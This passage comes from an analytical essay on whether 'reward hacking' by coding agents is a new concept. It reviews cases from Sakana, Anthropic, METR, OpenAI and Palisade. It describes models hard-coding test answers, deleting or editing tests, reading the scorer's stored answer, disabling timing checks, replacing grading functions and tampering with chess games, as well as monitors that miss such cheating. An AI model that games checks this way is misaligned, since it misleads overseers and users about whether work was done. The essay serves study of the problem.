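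Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a more embarrassing surprise in February 2025. It had announced a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed that the best of these ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, but outsiders could not confirm the gains.

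Sakana then said in a statement, quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and used it to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company wrote that combining language models with evolutionary search is powerful but can also "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

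Sakana's engineers published their results before they knew about the cheating, so their surprise was real, but it is harder to argue that this kind of cheating was new. Their system produced many candidate programs and kept those that scored well, much as GenProg had done, and it beat its grader in much the same way as the programs in Lehman's 2018 collection.

The label also had a history. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported the episode on 24 February under the words "reward hacking" and credited the discovery to a Twitter user who had gone through some of the kernels. Its author, Jack Clark, had written about the circling boat with Dario Amodei in 2016, so at least one person who applied the label to these new cases had been using the old ones for nearly a decade.

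### What Anthropic's classifiers found

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published the same month, is the best document supporting the surprise view. Its sixth section, "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", is less than a page long.

While evaluating the model, the staff noticed that it "occasionally resorts to special-casing" when it works as a coding agent. Usually it returned the expected test values directly, and sometimes it changed the tests to agree with its code. In the typical case they described, the model writes a general solution, runs the tests, sees some fail, debugs and tries again. After repeated failures, it sometimes adds special cases for the tests it cannot pass, often labeling them as such in a code comment. The special-casing happened mostly when the model could not find a complete solution, when the tests contradicted one another or when unusual inputs did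 not fit the general method.

Nobody could have predicted this sequence from the 2016 paper. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess has no reason to try tidying up first, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did try to solve the task honestly first. The way training rewards behavior can still explain this. Storing answers has an advantage only on tasks where honest attempts mostly fail, so a model could well learn to do it only when stuck.

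Anthropic explained in one sentence that the behaviour emerged "as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training". The phrase is again in quotation marks and has no source. OpenAI had used it for what o1-preview did in a test, but Anthropic used it for something that happened in training, and treated special-casing as a resulting habit. The phrase is used less carefully elsewhere in the card. It appears in the abstract without quotation marks, and it also labels one type of hint in an experiment on whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hints it relies on.

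User testing missed the special-casing because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts at a coding task. Automated text classifiers found it in transcripts of the training runs. Anthropic then described the pattern, introduced partial remedies before the launch, and gave some advice to customers who might still run into it.

This surprise therefore came in training, not in deployment, which matters for the origin of the concept because the score in a training run is a reward. An engineer who opens a training transcript and sees that the model returned the expected values and scored 1 can conclude, without having read any theory, that the model hacked its reward. The term "reward hacking" describes this transcript literally, which it does not do in OpenAI's case of the broken container.

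It is less certain how surprised the staff were, because their classifiers had instructions about what to look for. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic listed the kinds of reasoning it monitors, including "reward hacking" under plans to take harmful actions, and defined it as "solving a task in a clearly unintended way". The staff wrote that they first discovered some of the special-casing through this style of monitoring. They based the list partly on general worries about misalignment and partly on an early look at the model's reasoning, and they did not specify which of the two led them to include reward hacking. If it was the worries, then Anthropic found the behaviour because it already had the concept.

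They could easily have missed it. In the same monitoring, the classifiers checked the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. A company that sampled only ordinary conversations would not have seen the behavior, and so would have had no reason to name it.

Customers encountered the behaviour after the release. One programmer who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it constantly proposed ways to cheat. It offered to delete tests, switch off the program that checks for mismatched data types, and hard-code the answers needed to pass the tests. The programmer could refuse these changes because Claude Code asks for permission before making them, but compared the model's habits to those of a student struggling through a first programming course.

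An anecdote like this doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, and people who write about a tool online may be the ones it has annoyed. But Anthropic's own description changed in the same direction. In February it said the model special-cased "occasionally", and rarely in normal use. By May it described a tendency that had been "particularly pronounced" compared with the previous model, especially in settings such as Claude Code. By then the company had better measurements, and customers had had three months to report problems.

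The complaints came too late to have suggested the concept, since the February card had already described the behaviour and its typical course, and named it. They may help explain why the next card covered the subject at much greater length.

### The phrase gets a definition

The Claude 4 card of May 2025 has a section titled "Reward hacking", which opens with a definition that the earlier reports lacked. Anthropic wrote that a model hacks its reward when it finds a way to maximise its rewards that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose". The examples are hard-coding, where a solution outputs the expected values directly, and special-casing, where a solution is not general enough. Special-casing is treated here as a kind of reward hacking, although three months earlier it had been described as a result of it. The card's abstract puts the term "reward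 hacking" in quotation marks, but the section heading does not.

Anthropic based this section largely on its experience with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For one of the new tests, staff hand-picked difficult coding problems on which that model had tended to cheat, and checked that each had a reasonable honest solution. They developed new classifiers to catch the hard-coding they had seen and other ways of gaming a task. They also trained human reviewers to recognise hacks in Anthropic's coding environments. Then they studied the types of hack that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used and looked for them in the new models, where they found them less often.

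One of their examples shows how little the pattern had changed. Claude Opus 4 had to add size tracking to a query-parsing library. It worked out most of the formulas from the code and the tests, but it could not derive the size of 10 that one test expected for a particular input. After repeated attempts, it wrote that it was getting confused and would just implement whatever passed the test, and it added a branch that set the size to 10 for exactly that input.

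The order of events supports the surprise view more than any choice of words does. Anthropic's staff first saw the behaviour, gave it a name in quotation marks and described how it unfolded. They then turned the old model's failures into tests for the new one, and wrote the definition last. A team that had started from theory might instead have built a test for each of the six causes of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016.

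Anthropic's definition is evidence for the other side, because it amounts to the 2016 definition in plainer words. The examples and tests came from the company's own transcripts, but when Anthropic described what the examples had in common, it arrived at the idea its chief executive had published nine years before. This may be a coincidence, since there are not many ways to express that idea.

### METR's tests of o3

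By June 2025 the phrase was familiar enough to use without quotation marks. METR's post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that month, uses it in the title and, according to a footnote, applies it to any way in which a model cheats on a task.

METR had tested its tasks on people and language model agents, partly to make them hard to cheat on, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated. In one run, it had to write a fast kernel, which the scoring program would compare with a correct one. Its code traced back through the functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison between its answer and the correct one returned a match.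 On a programming contest task, it replaced the grading function with one that always reported success.

Before OpenAI released o3, METR tested an early version of the model and counted its attempts at reward hacking. On HCAST, one of METR's two suites of tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, the other suite, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR suspected that RE-Bench makes cheating easier because the agent can read the entire scoring function, which may also prompt it to think of cheating. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the two suites with different supporting software.

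METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, a successful cheat tends to produce an implausibly good score, so staff inspected the highest-scoring runs by hand. They found cheating in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run on those tasks. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and hadn't produced high scores. On HCAST, a high score can't reveal cheating in this way, because scores can't exceed 1 and an honest solution can also reach 1. There, METR used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a monitor to read the runs and report suspicious ones. Both methods produced many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

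METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see how much each missed. Both found the same two cases of reward hacking. The monitor found two more, and the scores revealed one that the monitor had missed. In total, the scores revealed three of the five known cases and the monitor found four. If the two methods miss cases independently of each other, the usual estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The scores would then reveal about half of all cases and the monitor would find about two-thirds. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and a well-hidden cheat would probably escape both methods, so the true total could be higher. METR warned that its figures might be significant underestimates.

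What counts as reward hacking is not always clear. On a task involving contest problems in the programming language Rust, the agent often wrote code to read the answers from the machine, mistakenly assuming they were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably instilled the habit, but conceded that it might not be cheating if there was nothing to find.

#### What o3 knew

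METR argued that o3's behaviour differs importantly from the older examples because modern language models can describe fairly well what their designers want. The program that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong. After o3 came up with the kernel that looked up the answer, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions had matched what the user wanted.

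An answer given afterwards does not prove what influenced the plan at the time. METR itself also raised the possibility that a model might disapprove of cheating in general but treat these tasks as a kind of game in which unusual solutions are welcome. So METR tried adding instructions to the task of speeding up the fine-tuning script, where o1-preview had copied the reference model. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results as percentages.

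| What METR added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 19 | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 16 | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 | 70% |

Twenty runs are too few to rank the prompts. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%, so the 95% for the second prompt does not show that asking for intended methods increases cheating. The experiment does show that none of the four instructions came close to stopping it. METR added that the model probably recognized the Alzheimer's story as made up, and might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

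People who took the same tests could have earned more money by cheating, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar. But they also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Others have repeated parts of this work on a small scale. In a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot in December 2025, a participant gave o3 the fine-tuning task 10 times, and another language model judged that o3 had cheated every time. Telling o3 that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference made no difference. When the participant added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, the judge model found cheating in 3 out of 10 runs. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, and it fits METR's suggestion that the model treats the task as a game, since disqualification is a penalty used in games. The participant called the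 effect brittle and did not claim to understand it.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* roughly compares five models on four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. The model o3 cheated by far the most, followed by o1-preview and then Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated less. The ranking depends on a single model's verdicts, but the three models that cheated most are the ones the early reports describe. OpenAI and Anthropic started writing about reward hacking when their models were doing a lot of it, as one would expect if the behaviour, rather than the literature, had drawn their attention to it.

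#### The pilot with OpenAI

In its ordinary tests, METR could read o3's answers and code but not its full chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before or between its actions. A pilot project with OpenAI gave METR a limited view of that text. METR wrote a prompt that turns a language model into a classifier, which estimates how likely it is that a task, chain of thought and final answer contain reward hacking. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had sent to o3, then shared the 15 with the highest estimates and 10 picked at random from the rest.

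METR's staff read the cases that the classifier had flagged and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. The hidden text was terse and often not in full sentences, but it was very similar to what o3 had openly written in its answers, so o3 probably did not invent the visible explanations afterward, at least in these cases. The pilot does not show how often o3 reasons about cheating. The fifteen top-ranked cases show only that the classifier's strongest flags are reliable, and the ten random cases reveal little about what it missed among the other 2,700 or so.

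METR was also wary of relying on such readings in future, because OpenAI had found in a March 2025 study that a model trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheats in cleverer ways that are harder for a monitor to detect.

### A new observation under an old name

None of this shows that anybody needed a new concept. A vet who diagnoses rabies in a species where nobody has seen it before has discovered something, and may be surprised, but she already had the concept of rabies. Similarly, a developer can discover that language models special-case their tests without forming a new concept of reward hacking. The reports from 2024 and 2025 do contain many new observations, all of which are compatible with this objection.

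The September 2024 card for o1 supports the objection better than it supports the surprise view. Ten pages before describing the broken container, OpenAI discussed whether its models might deceive users, and suggested that deception could come from "reward hacking during the RLHF alignment step". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses reward models, and the worry was that a model trained to satisfy users would become too agreeable. In this passage, the phrase has no quotation marks and has its familiar meaning from work on reward models.

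In their summary of the container incident, OpenAI's staff also saw elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking", terms from older AI safety theory for the tendency of agents with very different goals to gather resources and influence. The staff had probably read some of that theory. They may have left "reward hacking" uncited because they thought it needed no citation, and put it in quotation marks because they knew they were stretching the term. Quotation marks are poor evidence of a new concept in any case, since Amodei and colleagues also used them in 2016.

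The surprises of 2024 and 2025 are not good evidence that developers lacked the concept then either, because laboratories were still being surprised long after they had it. For more than two months in 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software, at first to pass messages to one another and later with an administrator's powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, although the company had been publishing on reward hacking for nearly two years.

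A defender of the surprise view could reply that the laboratories kept the name "reward hacking" but changed its meaning. The o3 model that METR tested knew, or could at least report, that its plan was not what the user wanted, which the boat could not do. If the term now requires that knowledge, the boat no longer qualifies and the concept is new. But neither Anthropic's definition of May 2025 nor the one from 2016 mentions knowledge. Under either definition, a solution counts as reward hacking if it scores well and defeats the purpose of the task, so o3's behavior and the boat's both qualify.

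The concept is new only if it classifies some cases differently from the old one. The best candidate for such a case in these reports is probably METR's Rust task, where the agent searched for answers that were not there. METR counted the search as reward hacking even though it could not have raised the score. A definition that requires a high score would exclude it.

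## Whether the older definition fits what coding agents do

An agent gains nothing by searching for answers that aren't there. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks released models also gain nothing from the cheating that users report. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he asked why everyone was calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking". The examples came from ordinary use after training had ended, when cheating could not earn the model a reward.

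If he is right, the 2016 definition misses much of what people now call reward hacking, and the laboratories inherited the term but not the concept.

### A deleted test that earns nothing

Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through a strategy that whoever set up the reward did not want. The CoastRunners boat fits this definition because it earned more reward by circling than by finishing the race. GenProg falls outside the definition because it involved no reinforcement learning, but it is similar in that its scoring function rated the empty list highly.

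He considers a customer who asks o3 to debug a program, after which the model deletes the failing test. It is hard to name any measure on which the deletion scores highly. It scores poorly on the customer's opinion, because the customer did not want the test deleted, and on the literal wording of the request, because deleting a test is not debugging. He also considers a customer who adds "don't cheat". If the model cheats anyway, it does the opposite of what the prompt specifies, so "specification gaming" seems no better a name than "reward hacking".

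Byrnes accepts that o3 may have got some answers right by cheating during training, and that this would have been reward hacking. But outsiders did not know whether it had happened. OpenAI might instead have trained o3 on tasks that no model could cheat on, which might have taught it to pursue results so ruthlessly that it cheated elsewhere. Anyone who calls the deleted test reward hacking implies that training once rewarded something similar. He would rather people state that hypothesis openly.

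One person who answered him distinguished the goal, which is what someone wants the model to do, from the proxy, which is how they score it. In most older experiments, the agent received the reward but wasn't told the goal. Developers now describe the goal in the prompt. The proxy is the reward in training and the score in an evaluation.

The commenter then imagined building some tasks with a scoring program and giving them to a friend, whose model gets high scores by doing something the builder did not want. Under the narrow definition, the builder cannot say whether this was gaming until the friend reveals whether the scores were used in training. The model's actions could be identical either way, so the commenter would give them the same name, even if nobody ever meant to train on the scores.

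This also addresses cases where the prompt tells the agent not to cheat, at least for graded tasks. The objection treats the wording of the prompt as the specification, while the reply treats the score as the specification. An agent that stores the answers after being clearly told not to has disobeyed the prompt but still passed the tests, because the instruction makes the goal clearer without changing what the tests measure.

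The reply is convincing for evaluations but much weaker for work done for customers, as the commenter partly conceded. When nobody scores the work, the closest thing to a proxy is the customer's belief that the model did what they asked. A model that deletes a test would be gaming that belief only if it hid the deletion and fooled the customer, and the commenter called even that case borderline.

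By the end of the exchange, the commenter was inclined to use "specification gaming" for cheating in either training or evaluation, and "reward hacking" mainly for cheating in training. Another reply to Byrnes proposed nearly the same distinction. A language model can learn what a task requires from a prompt as well as from a reward, so treating the two terms as synonyms hides where the requirement came from.

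### METR's footnote

In the footnote where it adopts the loose usage, METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried the habit over to evaluations that resemble its training tasks.

METR therefore agrees with the objection on the facts and states the hypothesis that others leave implicit, but it did not examine o3's training. In the comments under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the essay's writer replied that METR's results do not fully support the inference. Training with sound rewards might have made the model very persistent, and that persistence might have led it to cheat on tasks it could not otherwise finish.

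The hypothesis also affects what METR counts as reward hacking. When o3 searched for contest answers that did not exist, METR counted the search because training had probably instilled the habit. Another task allowed the agent to use only a small set of PyTorch operations. Many runs used forbidden ones, but the scoring program often missed this and gave them very high scores. METR left this task out because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for reward or had forgotten the instructions.

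So METR counted a search that could not raise the score as reward hacking, but did not count rule-breaking that raised it. In both cases it decided based on where the behaviour probably came from, which is much closer to the narrow definition than the footnote suggests.

### Faulty rewards and cheating on a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes separate names for the two things that people call reward hacking. One of these, misspecified-reward exploitation, happens in training, when the reward function reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want by giving it a high score. Diagnosing it requires knowing the model, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers would have preferred, whereas an evaluation transcript shows only how the model behaved.

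Task gaming means cheating on a task given in the prompt, whatever training produced the behaviour. A reader can recognise it in a transcript without knowing the reward. The essay's examples include everything in METR's post, but task gaming isn't limited to code. In one dataset, a user asks for a haiku about nature and explains that the score will depend on the syllables and the number of nature words, and the answer begins with the word "tree" five times.

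Either can occur without the other.

| | Training rewarded the behaviour by mistake | Training did not reward the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The model cheats on a task in its prompt** | An agent stores test answers during training, earns full reward and keeps doing it after release | An agent picks up cheating from documents about reward hacking |
| **The model does not cheat on a task** | A chatbot learns to flatter because its reward model prefers flattering answers | An agent misreads a bug report, repairs the wrong function and fails the tests |

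Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet belongs in the top left cell, since the company traced the model's special-casing to reward hacking in training. The distinction matters in practice because of the top right cell, since making the tests harder to exploit would not remove cheating that had another cause. Several experiments have produced cheating without a faulty reward, but they don't establish how much of the cheating in released models began that way.

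Flattery is a less clear case than the table suggests. The essay counts it as a product of faulty rewards, because the developers did not intend the reward model to favour it. Byrnes would not count it if the average user likes being flattered, and he guesses that the average user does. The classification depends on whose wishes matter. The same flattering chatbot could be a success for a company that set out to please its users and a case of reward hacking for a company that wanted accurate answers.

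The bottom left cell also includes some trivial cases. For example, a reward model might make a chatbot use the word "genuinely" more often than anyone intended. A more serious case is a model that learns to disguise its reasoning because its reward depends partly on a monitor's verdict on that reasoning. Neither case requires the model to cheat on the task in its prompt.

The bottom right cell keeps the concept from covering every kind of failure. The essay rejects treating any training process as having an implicit reward and then blaming that reward for whatever the model does wrong. This would make the concept unhelpfully broad, since every unwanted behaviour would qualify.

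Zhang's small models are hard to place in the table. Training mistakenly rewarded some of their wrong programs but apparently reinforced very little, since such programs didn't become more common. The models probably belong with the agent that misread the bug report, although the rewarded programs passed the tests and the agent's repair did not.

The essay recommends using "reward hacking" only for exploiting a misspecified reward, on the grounds that this is closer to the definitions in the literature. Under that usage, much of what METR and OpenAI reported in 2024 and 2025 would need another name, and the case that the laboratories inherited only the term and not the concept would be somewhat stronger.

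The 2016 definition concerns a formula that a designer writes down, without specifying whether a system is trained on it. Amodei and colleagues limited their discussion to reinforcement learning and supervised learning "for concreteness", but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. Nearly all their examples, however, involve a system that optimises the faulty formula. Their wording could cover an evaluation score, but they do not seem to have had one in mind.

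In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues deliberately used "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. All of these belong to an agent's development, not its later use, so this breadth does little to make the definition fit customers' use of the agent.

Krakovna's public catalogue now lists a case in which o1-preview cheated in a METR evaluation by only pretending to fine-tune a model. The entry must have been added after the event, so it shows that the term, as the catalogue uses it, covers evaluations now, but not that it did in 2018.

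### Whether the model's knowledge makes a difference

METR suggests that a lack of ability could explain older cases such as the boat, but not o3's cheating on tasks where the model could say that its plan went against the user's intention. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* treats the change as one of degree and warns that models might hide such behaviour to avoid a penalty.

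Reward hacking by agents that know what they are doing is a new kind of behaviour only if the older definitions exclude it. One sentence from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues seems to exclude it. When an agent exploits a buffer overflow in its reward function, they wrote, "From the agent's point of view, this is not a bug". The agent treats the overflow as part of how the world works, and so as a valid strategy like any other, with no sense of breaking a rule.

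But this describes how one agent sees its situation, and the definition does not require that view. The circuit that became a radio had no view of its situation. The cleaning robot, by contrast, might hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes, or pour bleach down the drain to look as if it has been working. To plan either trick, it would need some idea of what people know or expect.

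Some of the remedies Amodei and colleagues proposed also assume a knowing agent. They suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant deliberately and monitor. If the agent exploits one, an alarm alerts the designers, who stop it. They warned that a very capable agent could see through the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. They also suggested hiding from an agent how its reward is produced, which would be pointless if no agent could understand the process.

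The 2020 definition of specification gaming also does not exclude knowledge of the intended goal. To introduce the concept, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. Such a student normally knows that the teacher wanted him to learn the material.

The mathematical definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* doesn't take into account what an agent knows, because it represents the agent only as a policy. If a boat and a language model followed the same policy, the definition would apply equally to both, even if only the language model could say what its designer wanted.

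The model's knowledge matters for explaining the behaviour. If an agent cheats because it misunderstands the task, a clearer description may stop the cheating. METR gave o3 several clear instructions, and most of its runs still contained a plan to cheat. In 2016, the problem was how to specify the goal. With o3, the designer can describe the goal, and the model can repeat it accurately and still do something else.

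Some accounts depend on the model's goal, which is even harder to observe than its knowledge. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thinks the 2016 definition covered two different behaviours. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. He thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

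On this reading, special-casing was part of the concept from the start. His evidence about reward optimisation comes from an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude changed it in 8 of 33,000 trials, about 0.02%.

This distinction is difficult to apply to individual cases. TurnTrout concedes that nobody has a reliable way to test why an AI took a particular action. Even a chain of thought that mentions reward proves little, because the model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or may repeat text about AI from its training data. When o3 replaced METR's grading function with one that always reported success, it did something very like overwriting a reward function, but it may have done so only to finish the task.

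Some evaluators consider the model's state of mind when they sort cases. METR used a model as a monitor, with instructions to estimate how likely it was that an agent had cheated intentionally rather than by accident. This estimate helps people decide which runs to read and how worried to be. NIST leaves the model's understanding out of its definition of cheating, so it can classify a case without determining what the model knew.

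### The dispute over the chess games

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, set OpenAI's models against Stockfish, a chess program they were unlikely to beat. An o1 model tried to win by changing the position on the board or disabling its opponent, and o3 later did this to a greater extent. Palisade's fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, describes the models as cheating at chess by hacking their environment.

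In its paper, Palisade explicitly claims to demonstrate only specification gaming, as someone replying to Byrnes pointed out. People often cite the study as an example of reward hacking, but specification gaming is the more careful term, since Palisade did not examine the models' training.

A longer argument followed about whether the models had cheated at all. One critic noted that Palisade had given the models access to the computer's files and told them to look around and to win. Changing a game file is often innocent. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns properly in a lost position, or a player to practise finishing a won game.

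The critic compared the models to landscapers whose customer waves an arm at some scattered branches and asks them to clear up the mess. The customer should worry about them if they also demolish a clean white gazebo, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of sticks, that only shows the instructions were bad. The critic thought the chess prompt was bad in this way.

The study's defenders answered that the models had certainly learned the well-known rules of chess, and that most of the models tested had not tampered with the game under the same instructions. Also in the study's favour, o3 cheated even when it was not prompted to look around. One participant complained that nobody had ever asked whether the boat's instructions were fair before saying that it gamed them.

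The differences between models are the best evidence for the defence, since a prompt that simply asked for cheating should have had a similar effect on all of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because an ambiguous prompt could lead different models to different honest readings. Testing more versions of the prompt, including some that state the rules in full, would help.

Any definition that depends on the designer's intention is hard to apply when that intention is unclear. The speaker in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* says that with reward hacking "you kind of know it when you see it", and shows the boat as an example. The boat is easy to judge because everybody knows what a race is for. In the chess games, people saw the same moves and disagreed about how to interpret them. Coding tasks are usually clearer, because hardly anyone who asks for a function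 wants a table of the test answers.

### Other names

Some writers would avoid the problem by choosing a different word. The simplest is "cheating", which NIST uses in the title of its findings. An agent can cheat on an evaluation or cheat a customer, and the word implies nothing about training. But it suggests bad faith, which makes it odd for a boat or a circuit and contentious for the chess games. "Loophole-finding", one of the names suggested in the LessWrong exchange, sounds less like an accusation, but it suits an agent that exploits a weak test better than one that deletes the test.

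Another term proposed in the exchange was "deceptive instruction following", for when a model seems to do what the user asked but does something else. Its proposer admitted that the term attributes an intention to the model. The term would also exclude an agent that labels its special cases in a code comment, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did, because a user who reads the comment can see what the agent has done.

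Another proposal groups all misleading evaluation results under "eval hacking" and sorts them by whether they arise during or after training, and whether the AI acts strategically or by accident. In this scheme, reward hacking happens by accident during training. Task gaming is strategic, happens after training, and requires the model to realise that it is being evaluated.

The scheme separates two questions that the word "cheating" combines, but it sometimes classifies cases strangely. An agent that stores test answers without considering whether it is being evaluated would not be task gaming, even though its program is the same as that of an agent that did consider this. "Eval hacking" also covers developers who deliberately train a model on benchmark questions, in which case the model may have done nothing wrong. Since customers don't usually run evaluations, much of the behaviour that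 started the argument falls outside it.

### Four cases

Four cases make the definitions easier to compare. The first three use the digit-sum program from earlier, which stores the answers to three tests. An agent could submit it during training, in an evaluation or to a customer. In the fourth case, from METR, the agent writes code to read an answer file that does not exist.

| Case | 2016 definition | Specification gaming (2020) | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
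|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored answers in an evaluation | Yes, if a test score counts as an objective function | Yes | Depends on the model's training | Yes |
| Stored answers for a customer | Only if the customer's tests count as one | Yes, if the tests are the specification | Depends on the model's training | Yes |
| Search for answers that do not exist | No | No | Depends on the model's training | Yes, as an attempt |

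During training, a program that relies on special-casing fits all the definitions of reward hacking, including the one from 2016, because it earns the full reward and defeats the purpose of the task. Anthropic's classifiers found special-casing in training, which is strong evidence that the current concept was inherited from the older one.

Taken literally, however, the 2016 definition describes the reward formula rather than the agent. Three weak tests allow an easy solution before any agent has seen them, so a developer could have a reward hacking problem even if every agent so far has solved the task honestly. Amodei and colleagues also wrote about agents pursuing "reward hacks", which is closer to how people use the term now.

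The narrow definition is hardest to apply in evaluations. Two models could submit identical programs, and only one might count as an example of misspecified-reward exploitation, because only its training had rewarded stored answers. Outside testers such as METR and NIST do not normally see training records, so they could hardly ever use the term. Someone who studies causes can reasonably accept that limit, but an evaluator needs a word for what is in the transcript.

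Applying the 2016 definition to evaluations extends it only slightly. Someone has written a formula for success, and the program satisfies the formula without doing what that person intended. Unlike in training, nobody uses the score to update the model. The 2016 definition does not mention such updates, although most of its examples assume them.

When an agent works for a customer, whether the older definitions apply depends on what the customer supplied. If the customer supplied the three tests and the agent stored their answers, the definitions fit fairly well, because the tests are a written measure of success much like a developer's. The definitions may also apply if the agent deletes a failing test and the remaining tests pass, since passing tests is arguably the implicit measure of success in most software projects. Even the commenter who defended the wider usage found this case borderline.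 If there are no tests and nobody is deceived, the older definitions do not apply, and the objection succeeds.

The older definition is also harder to apply when an agent asks permission first. The programmer who complained about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code thought that its proposals to delete tests were "not technically" reward hacking, because the tool asked for confirmation. A proposal that the user refuses doesn't satisfy any measure, but it shows the same habit, which the programmer suspected was related to reward hacking in other settings.

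"Task gaming" covers all four cases, but if reward hacking meant only task gaming, the older examples that made the term famous would no longer count. Nobody gave the boat a task in a prompt, and GenProg had no prompt either when one of its programs returned an empty list.

The best candidate for a case that needs a new concept is the search for missing answers. It falls outside the older definitions only because the file happened to be missing. But METR already describes some attempts at reward hacking as failed, and the search is easily described that way too. Calling it a failed attempt requires only the older idea of what counts as a success.

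## Whether training on flawed tests causes the behaviour

The name "reward hacking" implies that a model cheats because training once rewarded cheating, just as training rewarded the CoastRunners boat for going in circles. Anthropic explained Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing this way, and METR suspected the same of o3, but neither published a comparison with a copy of the model trained on sound tests.

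The comparison to look for is between models that differ only in whether they were trained on flawed tests. Few studies make it, because most also change something else, such as the amount of training or the information the model has about the grader.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. Two use programming contest problems. The model gets three attempts, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass only by giving that wrong answer. In a third setting, the model has to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program, which the model can read, checks only that every task has an answer in the right format,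 so an invented answer earns full marks.

The other five settings don't involve code. A customer service bot can leave out the link to its rating form when a customer is angry. A sales assistant can reach its quota by recording a sale that doesn't count, and an email assistant can hide a message recommending a rival assistant. The last two settings use multiple-choice questions in which the model learns that a wrong or harmful answer will score highly.

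They then tested four pairs of models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after it. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and R1, and another was Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B. The later version cheated more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to reason by imitating R1 and QwQ-32B. The next smallest was DeepSeek's, at 56%.

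These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% means a model cheated 2.7 times as often as before. Averaged across models, cheating rose by 43% in the five settings without code and by 301%, or about fourfold, in the other three.

All of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards. If some had earned rewards by cheating on code, cheating would probably rise most on code, and it did. But Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors did not know whether the rewards were flawed, and they think the models may instead have learned to cheat from honest reasoning. Part of the rise may also reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier versions made too little progress in the harder settings to cheat at all.

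The experiments on reasoning effort are less informative. More time to think might make models reconsider if they cheat on impulse, or help them cheat if they plan it. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort cheated more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. A bigger reasoning budget therefore seems to explain little of what reinforcement learning changed.

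### Leaving a loophole open

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It describes two training runs for a coding model with 80 billion parameters, one that blocked the model from looking up answers and one that did not.

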